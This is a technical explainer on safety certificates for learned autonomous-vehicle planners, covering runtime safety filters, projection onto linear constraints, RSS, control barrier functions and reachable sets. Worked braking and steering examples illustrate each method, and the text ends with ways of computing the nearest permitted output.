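# Certifying safety constraints in learned planners for autonomous vehicles

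## What a learned planner is and what a safety certificate for it can say

A learned planner is a neural network that proposes the next motion of an autonomous vehicle or robot, either as a short trajectory or as a control command such as an acceleration and a steering angle. Developers train these networks on recorded human driving, simulated driving, or both. No existing method can prove that a network as large as those now driving cars will never propose a collision. Some designs therefore leave the network unverified and add a second component that corrects unsafe proposals before the vehicle acts on them. For example, the component can move a proposal to the nearest point that satisfies a set of linear limits, such as limits on acceleration or on distance from the lane edge. Such a component can support a safety certificate, which is a mathematical claim about the vehicle's motion, without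 any proof about how the planner works inside. The claim holds only under certain conditions, and most of the difficulty is in ensuring that they are met.

### From sensors to actuators

A conventional driving system works in stages. The perception stage uses raw measurements from cameras, lidar and radar to identify lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, with their positions and speeds, and the prediction stage estimates where other road users will go. The planner then chooses the vehicle's motion, a tracking controller converts that motion into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the actuators carry them out. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into route planning (which roads), behaviour planning (follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning, which produces either a short-term series of positions and times or, directly, an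 acceleration and a steering command.

In its classical form, trajectory planning is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} c(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \;\; x_{k+1} \in \Omega_{\text{free}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the vehicle's state at step $k$, $u_k$ the control, $c$ the cost of a single step, $T$ the number of steps planned ahead, $f$ the vehicle's dynamics and $\Omega_{\text{free}}$ the set of states clear of obstacles. The safety requirements are in the constraints after "subject to". A learned planner typically replaces the whole optimisation, including these constraints, with a pass through a network. The network may have learned to keep the vehicle in $\Omega_{\text{free}}$, but nothing in its computation enforces this.

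End-to-end networks absorb the earlier stages as well. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any system whose developers optimise the whole mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs for the final driving task. Early versions went straight from a camera image to a steering angle. Many current ones keep some recognisable internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the surroundings, and output a trajectory that a separate controller tracks. Trajectories make safety checks easier because a program can compare them with a lane boundary or another car's predicted position, whereas the effect of a steering command alone depends on the vehicle's state and on the controller.

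### Why training gives no worst-case guarantee

Most learned planners imitate. Developers collect pairs of what the sensors recorded, $o_k$, and what the human driver did, $y_k$, and tune the network $\pi_\theta$ to make the average error small, for example

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_k) - y_k \rVert^2 .$$

A small average error over millions of recorded moments puts no useful bound on the largest error among them, and no bound at all on the error in a situation that nobody recorded.

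Driving makes this worse because errors compound, a mechanism that Guan and colleagues trace through the literature. The training data come from places where a competent driver takes the car. When the network makes a small error, the car ends up somewhere slightly unusual, where the network has fewer examples to go on, so the next error tends to be larger. A recorded trajectory is also only one driver's choice. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the output with the lowest average squared error runs through the middle. Developers add examples of recovery from mistakes and build planners that output several candidate trajectories. Both can improve measured driving, but neither turns a low average error into a bound on the largest error.

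Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward, does not help here either. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees for each family of learning methods and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics. For imitation learning, it lists constraint satisfaction "via robustness margins or projection", which engineers add to the imitation.

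Testing may not be enough to fill the gap. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) cite an estimate that on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, a developer would need about 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate an improvement. In their own experiment in the CARLA driving simulator, they calculated how far fog would bias the steering of a network trained only in clear weather on an urban road. The bias was 0.69 of the tolerable amount at full fog, but 1.01 times that amount at 41% of full strength. A check at full fog alone would have passed this network, even though it left its lane on every lap in simulated fog.

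### Why a proof about the whole network does not scale

Formal verification computes a guarantee for every input in a mathematically described set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. This is hard for neural networks built from ReLUs, a common component that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Once every ReLU's on/off state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of states. *Complete* verifiers always reach the correct answer if they have enough time, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that for some families of networks any complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case. *Incomplete* verifiers replace each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds and finish much sooner, but they sometimes fail to certify a network that is safe.

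The annual competition for these tools gives a fair picture of what they can verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call network verification an open problem. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers because their proposers deliberately shrank them. Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be certifiable, but the winning tool still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about them, with 1,000 seconds for each. These tools also mostly analyse networks using idealised arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports single-digit solution rates on whole networks for verifiers that check a network's actual code.

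Most driving models are far larger. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents a deliberately small planner with 79.9 million parameters and compares it with rivals of about 4 billion and 10 billion. Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters, took 717 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card before *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduced that to 151 milliseconds.

The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on the set of inputs the proof must cover. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe has 138 million parameters, more than the light planner, but the property in question is whether changes to the pixels of a given photograph can change its label. A comparable proof for a planner would have to cover every scene the cameras might deliver, and nobody has a mathematical description of that set. Ghalan and colleagues also see the description of disturbances,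 rather than the solver, as the limit. They verified networks of 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs that only steer, at a constant 20 mph, for blends of a clear image and a degraded one from the same camera position. They deliberately kept the networks small because larger ones take more computation to verify.

In their survey of work up to June 2026, Guan and colleagues conclude in a heading that "Safety Guarantees Remain Limited". Most public papers on end-to-end driving offer better benchmark scores, collision-aware training or emergency braking modules rather than formal guarantees, and the verification of large end-to-end policies lags well behind their benchmarking. This conclusion applies to published research, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished evidence.

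### Bounding the output at runtime

The alternative is to constrain the planner's output instead of trying to prove anything about its reasoning. A safety filter is any runtime component that passes safe proposals and changes or replaces the others. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that it should keep the system within its safety constraints and, as far as those constraints allow, stay close to the original command.

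Projection is the kind of filter that follows this description most literally. A linear constraint is a limit of the form $a \cdot y \le b$ on the output $y$. Several together make $A(x)y \le b(x)$, where $x$ is the current situation, and the outputs that satisfy all of them form the permitted set. Given a proposal $\hat{y}$, projection returns the nearest member of that set:

$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y} \; \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x)\,y \le b(x)$$

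Suppose the car ahead is braking and the upper limit on acceleration is −1 m/s². If the network outputs −2, the car applies it unchanged, but if the network outputs +0.5, the car applies −1 instead. The safety argument doesn't depend on how the network produced its output, so it gets no harder as the network grows. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also need not repeat the argument when they change the controller.

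The idea is older than learned driving. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes what became known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as switching between a simple, high-assurance controller and a complex, high-performance one, so that the system keeps the simple controller's safety and gains the complex controller's features. The complex controller runs by default, but the switch rejects any command that might take the system outside the region the simple controller can handle.

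Aviation calls this runtime assurance, and it has saved lives there. The US Air Force's F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling wings level and then pulling up hard, and triggers the manoeuvre when that path would come within a set distance of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system pulled it out of the dive. The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering, because a pilot who had suffered one false pull-up would probably have switched the system off.

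Simplex swaps one controller for another, which can be abrupt. Later filters change the command only as much as safety requires. These include projection and filters that use control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach danger. Reinforcement learning researchers also adopted runtime assurance. Their versions, called shields, block or alter unsafe actions while the network is still learning by trial and error.

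Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories produced by the company's generative model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo's design is structured like Simplex but does not automatically have its guarantee, because that guarantee requires a checker simple enough to verify, and Waymo (2026) describes its verification layer as AI-based.

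Guan and colleagues warn that a strict filter can leave the car frozen in traffic, a lax one adds little protection, and either can hide a weak planner. They want papers to report how often the filter steps in and how that affects progress and comfort.

### The form of the certificate

Certificates for filtered planners share one logical form. Write $H_1,\dots,H_n$ for the assumptions and $S$ for the safe set, meaning the states from which the filter can keep the vehicle within its safety constraints from then on. Then

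$$H_1 \wedge H_2 \wedge \dots \wedge H_n \;\Longrightarrow\; x(t) \in S \;\text{ for all } t \ge 0 .$$

The words "from then on" exclude some states that violate no constraint yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything but is already outside the safe set.

For a projected planner, the assumptions come to roughly these:

1. Any output that satisfies the constraints is safe to execute until the next correction.
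2. The solver finds the nearest permitted output, accurately enough and in time.
3. A permitted output now leaves at least one permitted output at every later step.
4. The vehicle follows the corrected output to within a known error.
5. Where the proof relies on a network output that the projection does not control, such as a predicted path for another car, that output has the properties the proof needs.
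6. The situation $x$ that the sensing delivers is close enough to the true one.
7. All of this still holds in the conditions that the vehicle actually meets.

If the vehicle leaves $S$, at least one assumption has failed, so

$$P(\text{vehicle leaves } S) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(H_i \text{ fails}) .$$

The filter removes the quality of the planner's proposals from this sum, but everything else remains. Even a flawless solver cannot protect a pedestrian whom the sensors missed, and a guarantee based on a model of the vehicle no longer holds once the real vehicle departs far enough from the model.

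Engineers limit the seventh assumption by stating an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they design the system for. The domain can be narrower than expected. Ghalan and colleagues used one training recipe on two simulated roads and could certify the resulting network for fog on the highway but not on the urban road.

In this literature, "certified" means that a computed bound stayed within a limit, not that an authority has approved the vehicle. A certificate can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument for putting a vehicle on the road, which must show that the system is acceptably safe in a stated ODD. The planner still needs evidence of its own, because Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add confidence, not to replace engineers' confidence in the controller behind the filter.

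## How road hazards become linear limits on the planner's output

Projection requires the limits $A(x)y \le b(x)$, which engineers must first derive from the hazards on the road. A hazard such as a parked lorry or a kerb usually restricts the vehicle's position, whereas the planner's output may be an acceleration or a steering rate. Engineers connect the two with a model of how the vehicle moves. Four common methods are based on stopping distances, road edges, control barrier functions and reachable sets.

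### Stopping distance

In the simplest case the planner outputs one number, the acceleration $a$ that the car will hold until it next replans. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 27 m ahead. It replans every 0.5 s and can brake at 6 m/s². Braking from speed $v$ at a constant rate $B$ takes a distance of $v^2/2B$, so the car could stop within 18.75 m if it braked now. It does not have to brake yet, provided it can still stop after one more cycle. In that cycle it covers $7.5 + 0.125a$ metres and reaches a speed of $15 + 0.5a$, so the requirement is

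$$7.5 + 0.125a + \frac{(15+0.5a)^2}{12} \;\le\; 27 .$$

The inequality is quadratic, but with only one unknown its solutions form an interval. The lower end is far beyond what any brakes could do, and the upper end is 0.54 m/s². Together with the braking limit, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} a \;\le\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.54 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the form $A(x)y \le b(x)$. The situation $x$ enters through $b$. If the gap were 25 m instead of 27, the upper limit would be −0.92 m/s², and the car would have to start slowing down.

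Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, extends this calculation to a moving car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the minimum safe gap as

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ .$$

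Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ for a response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder. With $v_f = 0$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a braking rate of 6, the formula becomes the left side of the inequality above. RSS fixes $a_{\text{accel}}$ in advance and checks whether the gap is safe, whereas the example solves for the acceleration.

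When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response" from the rear car. The car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$ during the response time, and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. We can prove by induction that the rear car never hits the car ahead, because a collision can only happen after the gap becomes unsafe, and the proper response ends every unsafe period without a collision.

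The result depends heavily on the assumed $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. Suppose the obstacle in the example is a car moving at 10 m/s that can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It would travel at least 6.25 m before stopping, which raises the limit on $a$ from 0.54 to 4.7 m/s². If that car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the proof fails. Assuming an unlimited braking rate would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to treat every moving car as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters.

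Each nearby car puts its own cap on acceleration, and any acceleration at or below the lowest cap satisfies them all. This works because RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, leaving no acceleration that satisfies both.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the longitudinal rules of RSS for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other drivers follow common-sense rules. Their method has a milder version of this weakness, because it computes only the positions that other road users could legally reach, with some adjustment for individual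 misbehaviour. If a collision still happens, they can show that another road user broke the traffic rules.

### Road edges

The car must stay on one side of a straight road edge. If $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the edge and pointing off the road, and $q$ is any point on the edge, a position $p$ is on the road side when $n \cdot p \le n \cdot q$. For a planner that outputs a trajectory, this inequality is already a linear limit on each planned position.

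A car is not a point, though, and its front corner can cross the edge while its centre is still on the road. Pek and Althoff cover the car with three equal circles, centred on the rear axle, the front axle and halfway between. If the rear axle is at lateral distance $d$ from a reference path and the car points at an angle $\Delta$ to that path, the centre of circle $i$ is at

$$d_i = d + \frac{i-1}{2}\,\ell \sin\Delta \;\approx\; d + \frac{i-1}{2}\,\ell\,\Delta ,$$

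where $\ell$ is the distance between the axles. The sine is not linear in $\Delta$, but its small-angle approximation is. For a wheelbase of 3 m the approximation misplaces the front circle by about half a millimetre at 0.1 radians (6°), and by 6 cm at 0.5 radians (29°). The approximation therefore suits lane keeping much better than sharp turns.

Speed causes another nonlinearity, because lateral motion depends on speed multiplied by heading, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Pek and Althoff avoid this by planning in two steps. They first choose the speed along the path, under the limits $s_{\min}(t) \le s(t) \le s_{\max}(t)$, which they derive from the positions other vehicles might occupy. The speed at each moment is therefore known when they plan the lateral motion.

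### Control barrier functions

If the planner outputs acceleration and steering, a limit on position does not yet restrict the output. Control barrier functions supply the connection. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative elsewhere, and the control must satisfy

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from danger $h$ may fall quickly, but at the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

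The condition is linear in the control for systems whose dynamics are control-affine, which means that the control $u$ enters the equations of motion linearly: $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. By the chain rule, $\dot h = \nabla h \cdot f(x) + \nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u$, and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{-\nabla h \cdot g(x)}_{A(x)}\; u \;\le\; \underbrace{\nabla h \cdot f(x) + \alpha(h(x))}_{b(x)} .$$

The functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear in the state, because the current state is known when the filter corrects the control, so they all reduce to numbers. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) set out this approach and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) notes that with a single control input, as in car following, the condition simplifies to a cap on that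 input.

For the running example, a natural choice is the gap minus the stopping distance, $h = d - v^2/12$. The gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $a$, so $\dot h = -v - va/6$. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ the condition becomes

$$a \;\le\; 6\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At a speed of 15 m/s and a distance of 27 m, $h$ is 8.25 m. The car must then brake at 2.7 m/s² or more if $\gamma = 1$ per second, but may accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² if $\gamma = 2$ per second. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which a higher $\gamma$ makes the constraint less restrictive but more myopic.

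The 0.6 is also slightly too high, since the earlier calculation allowed only 0.54. A car that holds 0.6 m/s² for half a second will be about 8 cm short of the distance it needs to stop. The barrier condition held when the filter chose the control, but not throughout the cycle. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the condition only when the control is chosen is not enough for safety, and adds a margin for what can change before the next choice. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead limits how far $h$ may fall from one decision to the next, with a small buffer. The stopping-distance inequality is a check of this kind, since it requires $h \ge 0$ after one cycle. It needs no buffer because $h$ never rises during the cycle and is therefore lowest at the end. However, predicting $h$ one cycle ahead can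 make the condition nonlinear in the control, which is where the $a^2$ term came from.

Choosing $h$ is the hard part. The gap $d$ does not work by itself because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the acceleration, so the condition places no limit on $a$. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar, 2025) explains that position limits generally need a second derivative when the control acts on acceleration. The most common remedy combines a quantity with its own rate of change, which for the gap gives $h = \gamma d - v$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s with a 15 m gap would be at the boundary, and the condition would require it to brake at 15 m/s², more than twice what its brakes can deliver. The definition that Gacsi and colleagues use allows this because it puts no bound on the control. The function $h = d - v^2/12$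 includes the braking limit, so it never requires more than 6 m/s² while the car is in the safe set. Functions like this are hard to find for a car that also steers among moving traffic. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in complex driving, it remains difficult to construct a barrier function that can always be satisfied within the limits of the controls.

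Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, apply barrier functions to road edges of arbitrary shape. Maps usually store an edge as a polyline, a chain of straight segments. The gradient of the ordinary distance to a polyline changes direction abruptly near the joints, so they use a "pseudo-distance", which blends the directions of neighbouring segments to keep the gradient continuous. They differentiate the pseudo-distance twice so that acceleration and steering rate appear. They cover the car with three circles, and each circle has one limit for each of the two road edges, which gives six linear limits on those two controls.

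Xu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car 16 cm long, driven by a network that they had deliberately undertrained. Without the filter, the car hit the road edges an average of 7 to 29 times per 30-second run, depending on the map. With it, there were no collisions. However, the car could accelerate or brake at up to 40 m/s², which gave the filter a wide range of controls to choose from. They warn that an abrupt change in the road edge can leave no control that satisfies all the limits, especially when the controls are tightly bounded. The filter also ignores other vehicles.

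### Reachable sets

Engineers can compute where the vehicle could go and remove the controls that lead somewhere unsafe, instead of searching for a barrier function. The reachable set contains all the states the vehicle could be in at a given time, under any permitted control and any disturbance within stated bounds. To identify the unsafe controls, the computation must track which control leads to which state.

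Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, do this by writing the controls in terms of parameters $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, and the reachable states in terms of the same parameters. In the linear version of their method, a reachable position is

$$p = c + G\alpha + E\beta ,$$

where $c$ is a centre, $G\alpha$ is the effect of the controls, and $E\beta$ collects disturbances and approximation errors, with each entry of $\beta$ also between −1 and 1. Suppose the obstacle is a polygon, the set of points that satisfy $Hp \le k$. A point is outside the polygon if it violates at least one of these inequalities. For row $l$ to be violated whatever the disturbance, the parameters must satisfy

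$$-H_l G\,\alpha \;\le\; H_l c - \sum_j |H_l E_j| - k_l ,$$

where $E_j$ is column $j$ of $E$. This is a linear limit on $\alpha$, and so on the control. The sum in the middle pushes that side of the obstacle outwards by the largest possible disturbance.

In the running example, the method's limit on acceleration depends heavily on the time horizon and the controls it considers. If the car holds one acceleration for 2 s, with a disturbance of up to 0.3 m/s² either way, it travels at most $30 + 2(a + 0.3)$ metres. To stay within 27 m, it needs $a \le -1.8$. This is stricter than the earlier limit of 0.54 because it assumes the car can't brake harder after the first half second. It is still not strict enough, because in the worst case the car reaches the obstacle after 2 s at 12 m/s.

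Kochdumper and colleagues deal with the strictness by letting the control change partway through the horizon. They acknowledge that their basic method guarantees safety only up to the end of the horizon, unless engineers require each plan to end in a safe stop or add a separate fail-safe planner. In their driving tests the horizon was 0.8 s, less than a third of the time the car in the example needs to stop. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the filter reduced collisions from 10 to none, and the share of runs that reached their goal rose from 95.35% to 96.25%.

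The limits also depend on assumptions about other vehicles. Kochdumper and colleagues, like Pek and Althoff, allow for every movement that the traffic rules permit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, also project a learned trajectory onto a reachable set, but they first shrink that set using predicted paths for the surrounding cars. This is less cautious, and if a prediction is wrong, the projection will exactly enforce a wrong limit.

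### What the linear form costs

A set defined by linear limits is always convex, which means that if it contains two points, it also contains every point on the straight line between them. The free space around an obstacle is not convex. Suppose the centre of a car must pass at least 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right of the centre of an obstacle. Any set of linear limits that permits passing on either side also permits driving straight into the obstacle, so a person or program must choose a side before the projection can work.

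Kochdumper and colleagues add variables to the optimisation that can only be 0 or 1 and that select which side of each obstacle applies. Such problems are much harder to solve in the worst case, so the researchers also suggest replacing the free space with its largest convex part.

Pek and Althoff's program first checks whether braking alone avoids the collision and considers swerving only if it does not. For the running example, it would choose braking. A swerve would also be possible, since the car has 1.8 s before it reaches the obstacle at constant speed. With a steering delay of 0.3 s and an adjacent lane 3.5 m away, their formula gives a lateral acceleration of 3.1 m/s² for the swerve. Braking and turning share the same tyre grip, so if the tyres can deliver a combined acceleration of 6 m/s², 5.1 m/s² remains for braking.

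Linearising a curve also introduces an error, which can be on the unsafe side. In the running example, dropping the $a^2$ term raises the limit slightly, from 0.541 to 0.545 m/s², and so permits accelerations that the exact rule forbids. Replacing the curve with a straight line that lies above it between $a = -6$ and $a = 2$ is safe, but lowers the limit to 0.39. With a single unknown, nobody would do this because the exact answer is easy to compute. With several unknowns, there may be no alternative, and engineers must then add a margin at least as large as the worst error. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles to cover inaccuracies in the vehicle model. In the example, subtracting half a metre from the gap reduces the limit from 0.54 to 0.18 m/s².

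Even when the safe set is convex, linear limits that fit inside it exclude some safe motions. The shared tyre grip allows any combination of braking and turning inside a circle of radius 6 m/s². An octagon drawn inside that circle gives eight linear limits, but midway between its corners it allows only 5.5 m/s². Covering a car with circles also excludes some safe motions. Kochdumper and colleagues simulate a BMW 4.51 m long and 1.61 m wide. By the formula that Xu and colleagues use, three circles that cover it have a radius of 1.10 m, which adds 30 cm to each side of the car. This hardly matters on a motorway, but it could make the planner reject a gap between parked cars that a driver would use without hesitation.

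### Letting a network choose the region

A neural network can choose between passing an obstacle on the left or the right without weakening the guarantee. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) describes the safe outputs as a union of convex regions, each with its own linear limits. For a car approaching an obstacle, these regions could be staying behind it, passing on the left and passing on the right. A classifier network estimates how far the proposal is from each region, and the system projects the proposal onto the region with the smallest estimated distance.

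The scoring keeps the classifier from causing a violation. A region that already contains the proposal scores 0, and an empty region, which no output could satisfy, scores 1. Ordinary calculations settle both cases without the classifier. The system uses the network's estimates only for the remaining regions and keeps them strictly between 0 and 1. As long as at least one region is non-empty, the region with the lowest score is therefore non-empty, and the projected output satisfies its limits. Chung and Kousik prove that this holds however poorly the classifier is trained, though a bad classifier might send the car round the far side of the obstacle when the near side was closer.

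The proof assumes that the regions are correct. Chung and Kousik tested this on a double integrator, a point moving along a line under a commanded acceleration, with thousands of regions derived from a second neural network that had learned which states and controls are safe. None of the 3,000 simulated runs broke a safety constraint when they had formally verified the second network, but 0.67% did when they used an unverified one. They have not yet tried the method on anything as complex as a car.

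### Rules that do not fit

Many traffic rules are easy to write as linear limits. With a speed limit of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the car in the example must satisfy $15 + 0.5a \le 16.7$, so $a \le 3.3$. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* separates explicit rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, from implicit ones that are often cultural, such as keeping a safe distance. This distinction doesn't determine which rules fit the linear form. RSS gives a formula for safe distance even though the rule is implicit. A stop sign is explicit, but only the instruction to stop at the line limits the car's motion, while going when the way is clear requires a judgement about other people.

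Yielding is also hard to express as a linear limit. One of the five rules behind RSS is "Right-of-way is given, not taken", so even a car with priority must hold back if another driver is not giving way. That depends on the other driver's intentions, which an inequality in the car's own acceleration cannot determine. Linear limits can enforce a decision to yield, but another component must make it. When that component decides the car should yield, the software can place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the give-way line, and the stopping-distance limit will make the car stop before it. The component must also decide when to remove the obstacle.

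Some situations call for removing a limit. Under Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car should veer into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears in its path, provided it can do so without causing another crash, even if this breaks lane rules. A projection that treats the lane line as a fixed limit would block the manoeuvre. A police officer directing traffic can also override almost any usual limit, for instance by waving cars through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road. Before the projection starts, the vehicle has to recognise the officer, interpret the gesture and work out which rows of $A(x)y \le b(x)$ no longer apply.

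## How the nearest permitted output is computed

Once the limits for a given moment are set, correcting a proposal means finding the nearest point in the permitted set. With one limit, a short formula gives that point. With several, a program usually has to search for it, and the search can run out of time or end slightly outside the permitted set. Several methods shorten or control the search, but they often lose something else, such as the guarantee that the result is the nearest permitted output.

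### From one limit to several

A single limit $A_1 y \le b_1$, where $A_1$ is one row of $A(x)$, divides the possible outputs into a permitted side and a forbidden side. The shortest way back from the forbidden side is perpendicular to the boundary, so the nearest permitted output is

$$y^{*} = \hat y - \frac{\max(0,\;A_1\hat y - b_1)}{\lVert A_1\rVert^2}\,A_1^{\top}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal $\hat y$ breaks the limit. It is zero for a permitted proposal, so that proposal stays unchanged. The car in the running example may accelerate at no more than 0.54 m/s². If its planner also outputs a lateral acceleration $s$, the proposal $(a, s) = (2, 0.5)$ becomes $(0.54, 0.5)$.

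A second limit, $a + s \le 3$, stops the car from speeding up and turning hard at the same time. The proposal $(2, 3)$ breaks both limits. Applying the formula to one limit and then the other gives a permitted output here, but not the nearest one, which is $(0.54, 2.46)$, 1.56 m/s² from the proposal. Starting with the acceleration limit gives $(0.54, 3)$ and then $(0.27, 2.73)$, which is 1.75 m/s² away. Starting with the combined limit gives $(1, 2)$ and then $(0.54, 2)$, which is 1.77 m/s² away.

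With other limits, the second correction can undo the first. If the second limit were $s - a \le 1$, the first correction would move the proposal $(2, 4)$ to $(0.54, 4)$, and the second would move it to $(1.77, 2.77)$, which is far over the acceleration limit.

To find the nearest point for all the limits together, a program has to solve a quadratic program (QP), the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints. The solution satisfies $Ay^* \le b$ and

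$$y^{*} = \hat y - A^{\top}\lambda, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(A_i y^{*} - b_i) = 0 \;\text{ for every } i .$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how much limit $i$ contributes to the correction, and the last condition means that only limits the corrected output touches can contribute. In the example, $\lambda = (0.92, 0.54)$. The acceleration limit contributes $0.92\,(1, 0)$ and the combined limit contributes $0.54\,(1, 1)$, which add up to the full correction of $(1.46, 0.54)$. Given the list of touching limits, a program would only have to solve a few linear equations. Finding that list is the hard part, because $m$ limits have $2^m$ subsets.

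The nearest output also depends on how engineers weight changes in braking and turning. The distance used above treats 1 m/s² of braking and 1 m/s² of turning as equally large changes. If engineers weight squared lateral changes four times as heavily, because they want the car to hold its curve, the nearest output to $(2, 3)$ is $(0.4, 2.6)$. Both outputs satisfy the limits, so the weights change how the car drives without affecting the certificate.

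### Formulas that replace the search

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend the one-limit formula to several limits. For upper limits, their version is

$$y = \hat y - A^{+}\max(0,\;A\hat y - b), \qquad A^{+} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The formula moves each limited quantity that broke its limit exactly to that limit and leaves the others unchanged. This gives the nearest permitted point for $(2, 3)$, which breaks both limits, but not for $(2, 0.5)$. In the second case, the combined acceleration of 2.5 is within its limit of 3, so the formula keeps it at 2.5 while reducing $a$ to 0.54, which raises $s$ to 1.96. The result is permitted, but the car turns almost four times as hard as the network proposed. Min and Azizan point out that their formula does not in general make the smallest correction.

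The inverse in the formula exists only if $A(x)$ has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. $A(x)$ therefore cannot have more rows than there are outputs, although an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity share a row. Xu and colleagues place six road-edge limits on two controls, which is too many for the inverse to exist.

Rows that are nearly parallel satisfy the condition but can produce unrealistic corrections. If the second limit were $a + 0.1s \le 3$, the formula would turn $(2, 0.5)$ into $(0.54, 15.1)$, and no road car's tyres can deliver a lateral acceleration of 15.1. A third limit could rule this out, but three rows cannot satisfy the condition when there are only two outputs.

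*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does not need the rank condition because it tries subsets of the limits. For each subset no larger than the number of outputs, its program computes the nearest point at which all the limits in the subset hold with equality. It discards the points that break any other limit and returns the closest of the rest. The running example has three subsets. The acceleration limit alone gives $(0.54, 3)$, which breaks the combined limit. The combined limit alone gives $(1, 2)$, which breaks the acceleration limit. Both limits together give $(0.54, 2.46)$, which is permitted.

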